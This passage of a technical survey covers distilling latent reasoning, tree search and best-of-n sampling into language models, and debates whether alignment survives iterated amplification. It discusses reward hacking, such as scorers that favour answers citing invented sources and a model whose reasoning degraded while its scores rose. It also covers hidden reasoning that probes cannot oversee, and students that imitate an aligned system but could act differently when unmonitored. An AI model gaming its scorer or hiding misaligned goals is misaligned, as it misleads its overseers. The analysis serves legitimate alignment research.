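**Trajectory supervision** hides the steps gradually:

1. At epoch $e$ (a pass through the data, counted from 0), the program computes how many steps to hide, $m = \lfloor e/3 \rfloor + 1$.
2. It lines up the question, one latent slot for each hidden step, the remaining steps in writing, and the answer.
3. The loss counts the written steps and the answer. Once $m$ covers every step, it counts only the answer.

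In epochs 0 to 2, the model hides only the 180 and has to write the other three steps. Its latent vector is useful if it holds something like 180, because the model soon has to write "180 + 60 = 240". In epochs 3 to 5 it hides the 60 too, and from epoch 9 it writes only the answer.

| Training | Best accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 43.1% |
| No reasoning | 18.7% |
| Latent slots, outcome supervision | 18.3% |
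| Latent slots, trajectory supervision | 31.2% |
| The same, without resetting the optimizer at each stage | 24.7% |
| Trajectory supervision, vectors pulled towards the step's average embedding | 23.2% |
| Trajectory supervision, steps recoverable, one vector per step | 34.9% |
| Trajectory supervision, steps recoverable, two vectors per step | 39.1% |

Under outcome supervision, six latent slots gave no meaningful improvement. Most of the training signal reached the first slot, and the vectors drifted away from the region where the model represents words. Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern, scoring 33.8% with latent slots, 33.0% without reasoning and 60.2% with written steps. Fan and colleagues' judge did learn to find wrong steps from outcomes alone, but it wrote its reasoning in words that already had meaning, while latent vectors start without any.

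In the last three rows, training also supervises what each vector contains. In the rows marked "recoverable", a helper model has to reproduce the written step from the vector, and this worked well. *SIM-CoT* (2025) had earlier introduced supervision of single latent steps and reported more stable training.

Pulling each vector towards the average of the step's word embeddings made results worse. An average loses the order of the words, so "600 − 240" and "240 − 600" have the same average. To measure how much this matters, Chen and colleagues gave a model the exact averages for the correct steps. It scored 41.2%, although the last step contains the answer and a model that could read the steps properly should get nearly everything right.

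On ProntoQA, trajectory supervision scored 97.4%, while outcome supervision scored 78.6%, the same as no reasoning. Trajectory supervision also beat written steps, which scored 80.8%, but Hao and colleagues got 98.8% with written steps on the same benchmark, so the 80.8% baseline was probably undertrained.

### Intended steps or shortcuts

Hao and colleagues examined Coconut's reasoning by stopping it after one or two thoughts and having it continue in words. In one ProsQA problem, the model had to choose among four concepts linked to "Alex". After one thought, the most likely concept had a probability of only 0.33. After two, a concept reached through one of the other three had a probability of 0.87. They interpret this as a search that keeps several paths open. On a math problem, the first thought often translated into a number needed in the calculation.

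This shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. The pause-token experiment is a better test of whether the model uses it. Replacing the thoughts with fixed tokens that carry no information lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 34.1% to 24.1%, so the thoughts contribute there. The same change made no difference on the logic puzzles.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that disturbing the tokens of a written reasoning chain changed the model's behavior, while disturbing Coconut's latent tokens had very little effect. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and HotpotQA, Coconut also consistently relied on quirks of the dataset, which raised its scores without any real reasoning. The researchers conclude that the latent tokens are placeholders. This is convincing for those benchmarks, where many questions need recall more than calculation,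 but may not hold for arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of each written step could be recovered from the latent vectors. They froze each trained model, then trained a separate GPT-2 to write out the original step from the vector. The models with recoverable steps did best, followed by those with trajectory supervision alone, then those with outcome supervision. Two other kinds of probe gave the same ranking. Later steps in a chain were harder to recover than earlier ones.

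One result conflicts with Chen and colleagues' claim that accuracy is strictly bounded by the information that the vectors retain. The model whose vectors were pulled towards average embeddings scored 23.2%, compared with 18.3% under outcome supervision, even though its vectors were the hardest to decode. Vectors can also be easy to decode without helping the model answer. When Chen and colleagues required recoverable steps but trained only on final answers, accuracy stayed at 18.2%. The model stored the steps in a form the helper could recover, but answered without using them. Reading the steps with a probe therefore gives only weak evidence about how the model reached its answer, which makes hidden reasoning harder to oversee.

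### The best results so far

The numbers from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) nearly closed the gap between latent and written reasoning on GSM8K, and its looped model reasoned in 141 milliseconds instead of 964. On competition math, *Latent-GRPO* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to latent tokens, each a weighted blend of the embeddings of likely words. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) mixes latent tokens with ordinary text and keeps the numbers and arithmetic in writing. The first three rows of the table come from the looped model, and the last four compare the mixed method with written reasoning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both after reinforcement learning.

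| Test | Written steps | Latent or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| MATH-500 | 75.2 | 82.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.6 | 26.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8 | 25.8 |
| GPQA | 38.3 | 38.6 |

The difference in the last four rows came from reinforcement learning. When the Qwen model had only been trained to imitate examples, latent reasoning averaged 27.0% on these tests and written reasoning 29.9%. The model still reasons at length, with an average chain of 1,546 tokens instead of 5,466, a compression factor of 3.5. Its AIME scores are low by current standards, since Qwen3-14B gets 70.0% on AIME 2025 with ordinary written reasoning.

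*LaTER* (2026) starts from that stronger model and has it explore in latent space for a limited number of steps, then check and answer in writing. Without any training, this raised the AIME 2025 score to 73.3%, a gain of one problem out of 30, and cut the average length from 15,730 tokens to 10,661. With training, the score reached 80.0%. The paper's reason for keeping the written part is that hidden computation can do worse on tasks that need exact symbolic checking.

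Comparisons between latent methods are unreliable because results for the same method vary between studies. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), CODI reached 94% of the accuracy of written reasoning at twice the speed, and the paper's new method reached 97% at 3.9 times the speed. In the looped-transformer study, CODI reached only 82% of the accuracy of written reasoning on GSM8K (55.9% against 68.4%). That study trained on solutions in ordinary language instead of bare equations, which may leave more for the latent steps to encode.

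Models have internalized multiplication of up to nine digits with almost no loss of accuracy, and the two logic puzzles with none. Every example in these tasks follows the same few rules. On grade-school math, models have come within a point of the accuracy of written reasoning, but only with extra latent passes, and those that answer in a single pass still lose a lot of accuracy. Models have internalized only part of the reasoning for competition math. Stepwise internalization also absorbed only part of the reasoning for 11-digit multiplication, although Deng and colleagues cite an arithmetic-specific method that taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps. On long sequences of shuffles, the models that Li and colleagues trained without written steps mostly did no better than guessing.

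None of these experiments began with a pipeline of separate model calls. All the methods that worked need written reasoning steps for training, and in principle a tree's outputs, joined into one text, could serve as those steps, but length would be the obstacle. The full traces that helped most on graduate-level science questions averaged 8,741 tokens, and deleting a trace of that length at eight tokens per pass through the data would take almost 1,100 passes.

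## Distilling tree search and best-of-n sampling into a model

A model can also use many calls to get a better result without splitting the question, by producing several candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. Best-of-n sampling does this with whole answers, and tree search does it one move or reasoning step at a time. Both methods need many calls per question, as a decomposition tree does, and distillation can again shift that computation to training. This is easiest to see in board games, because the rules determine who won.

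### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on 9-by-9 Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges with stones. The expert is a search program, and the apprentice is a neural network that picks a move in one pass.

The search is slow because it runs 10,000 simulated games before each move. In position $s$, a simulated game follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

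$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $r(s,a)$ counts the wins after that move so far, $n(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried it, $n(s)$ counts the visits to the position, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favors moves that have won often and the second favors moves that the search has rarely tried. Once a game leaves the positions that the search has stored, random moves finish it. At the end, the search plays the move it tried most often.

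Expert iteration repeats four steps:

1. The network plays games against itself, and the program takes one position from each game.
2. The search analyzes each of these positions.
3. The network trains to predict the results of the search.
4. The next search uses the new network's move probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ as hints, by adding a bonus of $100\,\pi(a \mid s)/(n(s,a)+1)$ to the formula above. The bonus shrinks as the search tries a move, so a bad hint wastes some simulations but doesn't decide the move.

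In its full version, the network predicts both the search's moves and the chance of winning, $V(s)$. With $z = 1$ for a won game and 0 for a lost one, the loss on one position is

$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\log \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; z\log V(s) - (1-z)\log\big(1-V(s)\big).$$

The first term trains the network on visit counts, which record how often the search tried each move, and not just on the move it chose. If the search tried one move 5,100 times and another 4,900 times, the targets are 51% and 49%, so preferring the second move adds little to the network's loss. If the chosen move were the only target, the second would count as a mistake. Anthony and colleagues trained a network on each kind of target. Both failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit counts was 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games between them.

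AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for Go, uses the same idea, which its developers arrived at independently. Its loss is

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\log p(a \mid s) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $p$ and $v$ are the network's move probabilities and predicted result, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. In AlphaGo Zero, $z$ comes from games that the search itself played. The Hex program took it from games between copies of the network, which are weaker but much cheaper. According to Anthony and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

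In the first round in Hex, a network trained on 400,000 moves from an unguided search won 87 of 162 games against that search on its own, so a single pass through the network was about as good as 10,000 simulated games. When the network then guided the search, the search won 97% of its games against the unguided version. The guidance made the search half as fast, but an unguided search running twice as many simulations in the same time would have won only 56%.

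In further training, the search analyzed another 7.4 million positions. At 0.3 seconds each, this would take one machine about 26 days. The final search won 59.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, even though MoHex ran ten times as many simulations per move. Anthony and colleagues couldn't test against a newer MoHex, which was about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board.

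A Hex search can reject moves the network suggests because it plays games to the end and counts wins. Iterated amplification has no external objective like winning a game, which Christiano and colleagues call the key difference between the two methods. Best-of-n sampling falls between them because a separate scorer rates the answers, but for most questions that scorer is another trained model whose scores can be wrong.

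### What best-of-n does to a model's answers

Suppose a model gives answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and no two answers get the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than $y$, also called the quantile of $y$. For a randomly drawn answer, $F$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers has a quantile below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which happens with probability $u^n$. The density of the winner's quantile is the derivative of this, $n u^{n-1}$, while a single answer has a density of 1 everywhere. Best-of-n sampling therefore gives answer $y$ with probability

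$$p_n(y) = n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,p(y).$$

The winner's average quantile is

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The best of $n$ answers beats one more answer from the same model with probability $n/(n+1)$, because the extra answer has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being the best of all $n+1$.

The KL divergence from the original model is the average of $\log\,(n F^{n-1})$ over winners. The average of $\log u$ under the density $n u^{n-1}$ is $-1/n$, so

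$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_n \,\|\, p) = \log n + (n-1)\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\Big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $n = 4$, the average quantile is 0.80 and the divergence is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats. With $n = 16$, they are 0.94 and 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.84 nats. Quadrupling the number of samples raises the average quantile by 0.14 and nearly triples the divergence from the original model.

Best-of-n mostly removes bad answers. With $n = 4$, a median answer becomes half as likely as before, and with $n = 16$ it becomes 1/2,048 as likely. No answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely, so a solution that the model finds once in a million tries appears at most 16 times in a million after best-of-16.

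The formulas assume that a model hardly ever gives the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that both are only upper bounds in general. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the scorer favors one of them. Even if the model always gave the favored answer, the divergence would be only log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 at $n = 16$ and keeps growing with $n$. The formula is accurate for long texts, where each possible answer is improbable. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, or about 0.0005 nats when $n = 16$ and $\delta$ is one in a million.

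Best-of-n also makes nearly optimal use of a given divergence from the original model. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) calculate that its win rate against the original model is less than one percentage point below the highest that any method could reach at the same divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n approaches the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as texts get longer, provided that $n$ grows exponentially with their length.

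Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, found an exact link to reinforcement learning. When answers don't repeat, the best-of-n distribution is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log F(y)\big] - \frac{1}{n-1}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

The reward here is the logarithm of an answer's quantile, so it depends only on how the scorer ranks the answers. An answer at the first percentile gets −4.6, the median gets −0.7 and the top answer gets 0. Improving an answer from terrible to average therefore raises the reward far more than improving it from average to excellent.

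### Getting the best of n in one try

The obvious way to distill best-of-$n$ is to draw $n$ answers to each question and train the model on the winners. In theory this reaches the best-of-$n$ distribution $p_n$, since it minimizes the forward divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_n \,\|\, \pi)$. In practice, Gui and colleagues found only a marginal improvement over the original model. Part of the reason is that the method discards $n-1$ of every $n$ answers, along with the information that they were worse. Three methods published in mid-2024 make more use of the scores.

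BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues propose, trains on both the best answer $y_b$ and the worst answer $y_w$. Its loss is

$$-\alpha\log\pi(y_b) + (1-\alpha)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_b)}{\pi(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_w)} - (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}\right]^2.$$

The sum inside the brackets sets how far apart training should push the two answers, and it follows from the best-of-n formula. With $n = 4$, it is 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 5.5, so the odds of the best answer against the worst should grow by a factor of about $e^{5.5}$, or 245. The first term is needed because the second controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Without the first term, the model can make both answers less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

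Variational best-of-n minimizes the backward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_n)$. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, train the model by reinforcement learning, using answers that the student itself writes. They show that their objective is always at least

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log F(y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p),$$

which has the same form as ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but with the log quantile in place of the raw score. To estimate quantiles, the trainer samples answers from the original model once, before training starts. After that $n$ is just a number in the formula, so aiming for best-of-100 takes no more samples than aiming for best-of-4. Estimates from 250 samples were statistically indistinguishable from estimates from 600 on all 5,000 prompts tested.

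BOND, developed at Google DeepMind, combines the two divergences:

$$(1-\beta)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_n \,\|\, \pi) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_n).$$

The forward part is supervised learning on the winning samples, and the backward part is reinforcement learning on the log quantile. In a summarization test with $n = 8$, weighting the two parts equally brought the student close to best-of-8 on both measures. Training on the forward part alone produced answers at clearly lower quantiles.

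BOND also works in rounds. The better of two best-of-2 answers is a best-of-4 answer, so $M$ rounds of distilling best-of-2 amount to distilling best-of-$2^M$. If each round works perfectly, the average quantile rises from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94 over four rounds. The gains shrink, but each further round still adds nearly 0.7 nats of divergence.

In the version for large models, the trainer draws one answer per prompt from the student and two from an anchor, which is a running average of recent versions of the student. The student trains on the better of the two anchor answers. The student's own answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers and 0 otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, which is exactly the log of its quantile. For other answers, the average reward only approximates the log of the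 quantile. Sessa and colleagues describe this as applying the principles behind iterated amplification, with sampling and comparing in place of splitting a question.

### Compared with reinforcement learning

Sessa and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with BOND and, for comparison, with REINFORCE, a standard form of reinforcement learning, at four KL penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. At equal KL divergence, BOND reached a higher reward than REINFORCE did at any of the four strengths. BOND's divergence grew steadily during training, whereas the outcome of REINFORCE depended heavily on the penalty chosen beforehand. Google used BOND for several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

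Amini and colleagues had a GPT-2 model write movie reviews and scored them with a sentiment classifier, which gave more positive reviews higher scores. They trained many models with each method and counted how many lay on the frontier, meaning that no other trained model did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. PPO is the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

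| Method | Share of frontier, win rate against KL | Share of frontier, reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

BoNBoN does badly here, although Gui and colleagues found it much better than DPO and a related method, IPO, on dialogue and summaries. In their tests, it beat the original model about 85% of the time, and the baselines with similar win rates changed the answers more, sometimes nearly doubling their length. They didn't compare BoNBoN with reinforcement learning. In both studies the researchers' own method did best, and the models and tasks differed, so it is unclear which loss is best. The evidence that matching best-of-n beats the usual KL-penalized objective is somewhat stronger, because the BOND and variational best-of-n papers reached that result independently.

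In Amini and colleagues' summarization test, no student matched the procedure it was copying, and best-of-100 sampling had the highest average reward at every sampling temperature. For one Reddit post, the original model's summary scored 3.1, PPO's 4.6, variational best-of-n's 6.8 and the best of 100 samples 9.2. The order was the same on average at low temperatures, but at higher ones variational best-of-n and PPO beat the original model about equally often. Yu and colleagues' students sometimes beat the slow procedures they copied, but those procedures made scattered mistakes that training could average out. A best-of-n student instead has to learn what the winning samples have in common.

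Later papers include *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), which covers training the scorer itself on best-of-n choices, a 2025 paper on soft best-of-n sampling, and *Faster WIND*, which is meant to speed up iterated distillation.

### Searching over reasoning steps

Best-of-n compares finished answers, so it can't keep a good beginning and replace a bad ending. Choosing the best continuation block by block can. Beirami and colleagues report that this usually gives a similar balance of reward and divergence with an $n$ ten times smaller. With three blocks and four candidates for each, the model writes 12 blocks, while trying every combination would require comparing 64 full answers. But the scorer has to judge unfinished text.

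Tree of thoughts applies this to reasoning. In the version that Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, used, it works as follows:

1. The model writes ten candidates for the next reasoning step.
2. The same model judges each one several times as "likely" (10 points) or "impossible" (1 point) to help answer the question, and the program averages the points.
3. The program keeps the five best partial solutions and has the model write ten continuations of each.
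4. This repeats until a candidate contains a final answer.

To produce a four-step solution, the search generates 160 candidate steps (10 + 50 + 50 + 50) and evaluates each several times, while an ordinary chain of thought generates only four steps. On average, the search took more than 50 times as long as a single chain.

The usual way to distill such a search is to train on the path it selects. Zhang and colleagues point out that this wastes the rejected steps. Their method pairs every step $z^w$ on the selected path with each rejected alternative $z^l$ that continued from the same point. One four-step path can yield up to 36 pairs this way instead of a single example. Training then uses the DPO loss on each pair,

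$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(z^w \mid s)}{p(z^w \mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(z^l \mid s)}{p(z^l \mid s)}\right),$$

where $s$ is the question and the steps so far, $p$ is the original model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the selected step becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Afterwards, the model writes an ordinary chain of thought with no search.

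Zhang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets of questions, fact checking and arithmetic, with Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, and at most 9.7, over the original model's chain of thought. The trained models were about as accurate as the full search, and sometimes more accurate. The training used no correct answers, since the model judged its own steps. However, the researchers chose kinds of tasks on which tree of thoughts already helped these models, so the average gain is probably smaller on others.

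The pairs also contain predictable errors. If two of the ten candidates say the same thing in different words and only one is on the selected path, training makes the other less likely even though nothing is wrong with it. The search's choices must still be informative on average, since the method worked.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method used in Hex, can replace the simpler search. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work that trained language models on reasoning paths found this way, but that work relied on known answers and needed separate models to propose and evaluate steps. It is closer to expert iteration because a known answer determines whether a path succeeds, as the rules of a game determine who wins. The value of a reasoning step, like that of a Hex move, also depends on where it leads. *Math-Shepherd* scored a step by its successful completions, much as the search in Hex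 counts wins.

Another option is to train the model on the whole search written out as text, including the failed branches. The pairs above teach the model to avoid rejected steps, whereas a written-out search teaches it to take a wrong step, notice and go back. *SkillFactory*'s rearranged attempts were a small version of this, and they helped mainly as preparation for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way has to search when it runs, so it saves less time than a student trained on pairs.

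### When the scorer is wrong

All these methods push a model towards whatever the scorer ranks highest, so more search helps only as long as the top-ranked answers are good. A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can fail. Suppose 1% of a model's answers cite a source that doesn't exist, and the scorer ranks these above all the others because they look well supported, but ranks the others correctly. An answer with a made-up source is worth 0, and each remaining answer is worth the fraction of the remaining answers that are worse than it.

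Best-of-n picks a sound answer only if all $n$ samples are sound, so the average true value is $0.99^n \times n/(n+1)$. The table shows the results of successive rounds of best-of-2, assuming each round of distillation works perfectly.

| Rounds | Equivalent $n$ | Average quantile, according to the scorer | Answers with invented sources | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.50 |
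| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.94 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.98 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 8 | 256 | 1.00 | 92% | 0.08 |

The true value peaks at about $n = 10$ and then falls sharply, while the scorer's own measure improves in every row. Yet the scorer correctly orders 98% of randomly chosen pairs of answers, which would look excellent on an ordinary test of a reward model.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a more general version of this. Its construction gives a small set of answers the same top score and puts all the true reward on the ones that the training method chooses least often. The scorer misorders few pairs, but any method that relies on it can lose a lot of true reward, so switching from best-of-n to reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem.

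Distillation removes a practical limit on $n$. A developer who runs best-of-256 on every question has to generate 256 samples each time, and will probably settle for a much smaller $n$. Eight rounds of BOND aim for the same distribution with two anchor samples per prompt at each step, and variational best-of-n can aim for it by changing one number. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an $n$ eventually over-optimizes the reward, citing work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on how this scales. They present not having to choose a penalty strength in advance as an advantage of their method, but a developer can't tell from the rising reward when to stop.

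They also conjecture that best-of-n is harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning because it uses only the answers' ranks. This is plausible for a scorer that occasionally gives an absurdly high score, since a top-ranked answer is treated the same whether it scores 10 or 10,000. Using ranks doesn't help with the invented sources, where the ranking itself is wrong.

Palandye and colleagues' math model, described earlier, is a measured example of this kind of failure, although it learned by reinforcement learning instead of from a search. It was trained only to match numbers, and it became more accurate while its reasoning got worse. The problem was visible only in the scores of a separate judge of the reasoning, which played no part in the reward.

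The best-of-n studies are less able to detect such flaws. Gui and colleagues treated a single reward model as the true standard, so any errors in it couldn't show up. Amini and colleagues were more careful in their summarization test and evaluated with a larger reward model than the one they trained against. Best-of-100 still scored highest, which suggests that the scorer's flaws hadn't outweighed the benefit of selecting from 100 samples. But both reward models came from the same family, and an output that exploits a shared mistake would score higher on both.

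## Whether alignment survives distillation

A student that matches a tree's answers on a test has copied what the tree does on questions like those in the test. Christiano also wanted trees because a group of careful people and helpful models might stay aligned as it became more capable. He calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its overseer wants, even if it misunderstands the overseer or does the job badly. For distillation to be useful for safety, the student has to learn the tree's aims as well as its answers.

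### The argument by induction

Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, begins with a trade-off. Suppose a developer trains a personal assistant on how satisfied its user turns out to be. The assistant may discover strategies that no human would think of, but the reward only approximates what the user cares about, and a strong optimizer can score well while doing harm. If the assistant instead learns to copy how an expert does the job, the risk is much lower, but it won't become much better than the expert. Christiano's idea was to get past human ability while using only the narrow, safer kind of training. The argument that this works has four steps:

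1. A human overseer, H, trains a model $A_0$ to do an assistant's tasks as H would.
2. H delegates to many copies of $A_0$. One schedules meetings, one orders lunch, one balances the budget, and H combines the results. The group makes better decisions than H alone. Since each copy acts as a human assistant would, the group should be as aligned as H.
3. Narrow training produces $A_1$, which makes the group's decisions quickly. If the group was aligned and the training added nothing of its own, $A_1$ is aligned.
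4. H now works with copies of $A_1$, the new group trains $A_2$, and so on.

Steps 1 and 3 need a training method that doesn't introduce goals the overseer lacks or lose things the overseer values. Step 2 needs a way to combine aligned calls without the combined system pursuing something nobody wanted. Step 4 needs people who can solve arbitrarily hard problems given enough time, enough memory and assistants about as capable as themselves. Otherwise, the improvement stops at some level. Cotra thought these conditions were necessary but probably not sufficient.

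A reader commenting on the post calculated how many humans each model imitates. If $A_0$ contributes nothing and every group consists of one human and two copies of the latest model, then $A_1$ imitates one human, $A_2$ imitates three and $A_n$ imitates $2^n - 1$, which is 1,023 after ten rounds.

Small risks also add up over the rounds. If each round had an independent 95% chance of preserving alignment, ten rounds would have a 60% chance. To get 95% over ten rounds, each would need about 99.5%. Smaller steps make each round safer, because the overseer is nearly as capable as the model it oversees, but they require more rounds. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calculates the number of levels that gives the best chance of success in nested oversight, where each trusted model oversees a stronger one. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the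 system is 400 Elo points stronger than the original overseer, a gap at which the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about 9%. The chance falls further as the gap grows. These figures suggest that an induction with small steps can fail well before the systems become vastly superhuman, but they aren't a forecast for iterated amplification, because the paper treats oversight as a contest between two sides.

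### Harmless parts and a harmful whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) disputed several of these steps in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, and the published version includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky's objection to step 2 borrows a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room answers questions in Chinese. Searle used the example to make a point about understanding, while Yudkowsky uses it to argue that the man has no influence over what the room orders at a restaurant. In the same way, he argues, if good people each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, their goodness has no effect on the result.

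Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a version of the tree in which each person works for a single day and nobody sees the whole picture. Yudkowsky asked how people who started the day knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the evening would ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives and can't be explained with an everyday metaphor. He could only imagine them mechanically running a program smarter than they were, in which case they couldn't tell whether the method served a good or bad purpose.

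Smaller trees can have the same problem. An overseer might split "What should I do for this user?" into "What does the user value?" and "Which action best serves those values?" Both questions are harmless, but the combined answer is an action chosen to score as high as possible on an approximate description of the user's values, which is the danger that narrow training was supposed to avoid.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts can carry out misaligned optimization, and said he had never argued that a system of aligned parts is aligned. He thought a system becomes misaligned because of particular optimization pressures, so the task is to start with weak agents that aren't under such pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He considered it an empirical question whether hard problems can be split that way, and suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would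 predict different results.

Eight years later, the evidence still doesn't settle whether alignment survives distillation. The decompositions that Ought refined were simple enough for one person to follow in full, so they never tested the case that worries Yudkowsky. The model trained on the 2018 puzzles did learn to do what no single call could, but its overseer was an algorithm that was correct by design. The transit tree is also a poor test, because anyone reading its top node can understand the subanswers about cost, riders and risk.

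Even if the splitting works, a manipulative argument that misleads the overseer at one node could spread to other nodes through that overseer's answers, and a larger tree has more nodes where this can start. Christiano proposed limiting how much any overseer can read at once, so that researchers could check its behavior on every possible input. He guessed that a set of $10^8$ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of $10^{30}$ would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, these sizes correspond to phrases of two words and about seven words.

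This fix would give up the judgment that made people attractive as overseers, because a person who sees two words at a time can't use it. They would translate a sentence badly, for instance, because they could never see all of it. A lookup table could replace them, so the researchers would have to work out in advance how to break every task into tiny explicit steps. The scheme would then rely much less on imitating how people think and much more on instructions for thinking that people had already written.

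### How exact a copy has to be

For steps 1 and 3, the question is what kinds of error a student can make and still be safe. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It's easy to check that the program solves them and to train a model to write programs that do, but much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. He calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem, where X is the property one can test. He was interested in Christiano's idea because the outputs of an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have exactly the same properties as the person's, which would avoid the problem completely.

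A trained student never matches the original exactly, though, so the safety of the scheme depends on how they differ. A copy that behaved just like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent would probably be fine, but one that a judge couldn't distinguish from him in conversation might not be, because it could differ in any way the judge failed to notice. Statistical closeness doesn't help much either. If a student agrees with its tree on 99.9% of a million answers, the other 1,000 could contain only rounding errors in cost estimates, or they could be the only answers that mattered.

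A student trained to match an aligned tree could do so for reasons of its own, and act differently once the situation changes. Yudkowsky has compared training with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes and produced creatures with hundreds of other goals. In the discussion under the critique, Christiano replied that evolution made no effort to prevent this, whereas a developer can. The developer can train on situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, including situations that look unmonitored, and can have a system nearly as capable as the student guide the training. Christiano also thought that training a model to accept correction is closer to breeding an animal for docility than to breeding it to care about some complicated goal.

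Yudkowsky also argues that exact imitation takes more ability than doing the task well. Building a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century player, is easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. So a model that could faithfully imitate a person would already be more capable than the person. If it weren't aligned, it could hide harmful behavior in the imitation, and if developers already knew how to align it, they wouldn't need the scheme.

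Christiano accepted that perfect imitation wasn't realistic and said that his approach doesn't depend on it. He expected the copies to make many mistakes, and wanted to arrange things so that a copy could be much less competent without becoming misaligned. Two methods would do this:

- *Informed oversight* has a more capable system evaluate the student's actions with some insight into how the student arrived at them, for example by sharing weights between the student and a model that explains its behavior. The more capable system is the amplified one, so the induction provides it.
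- *Worst-case techniques* look for situations in which the student is likely to behave badly, or for proof or internal evidence that it won't.

Christiano called both hard, and said that if either proved impossible, he would largely conclude that the plan was doomed. His claim is much weaker than the induction might suggest. In his account, distillation alone doesn't preserve alignment, so something else has to check each student, and that check has to work in every round.

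Such checks can be expensive. Yudkowsky worked through an earlier version, in which a developer trains a million predictors in the hope that at least one is honest and then removes dishonest ones by comparing their predictions with what real people do. A dishonest predictor may need to put only a millionth of its probability on harmful messages. Each comparison then counts against it by about one part in a million, and after seven million comparisons the odds are

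$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{7 \times 10^6} \approx e^{-7} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}100}.$$

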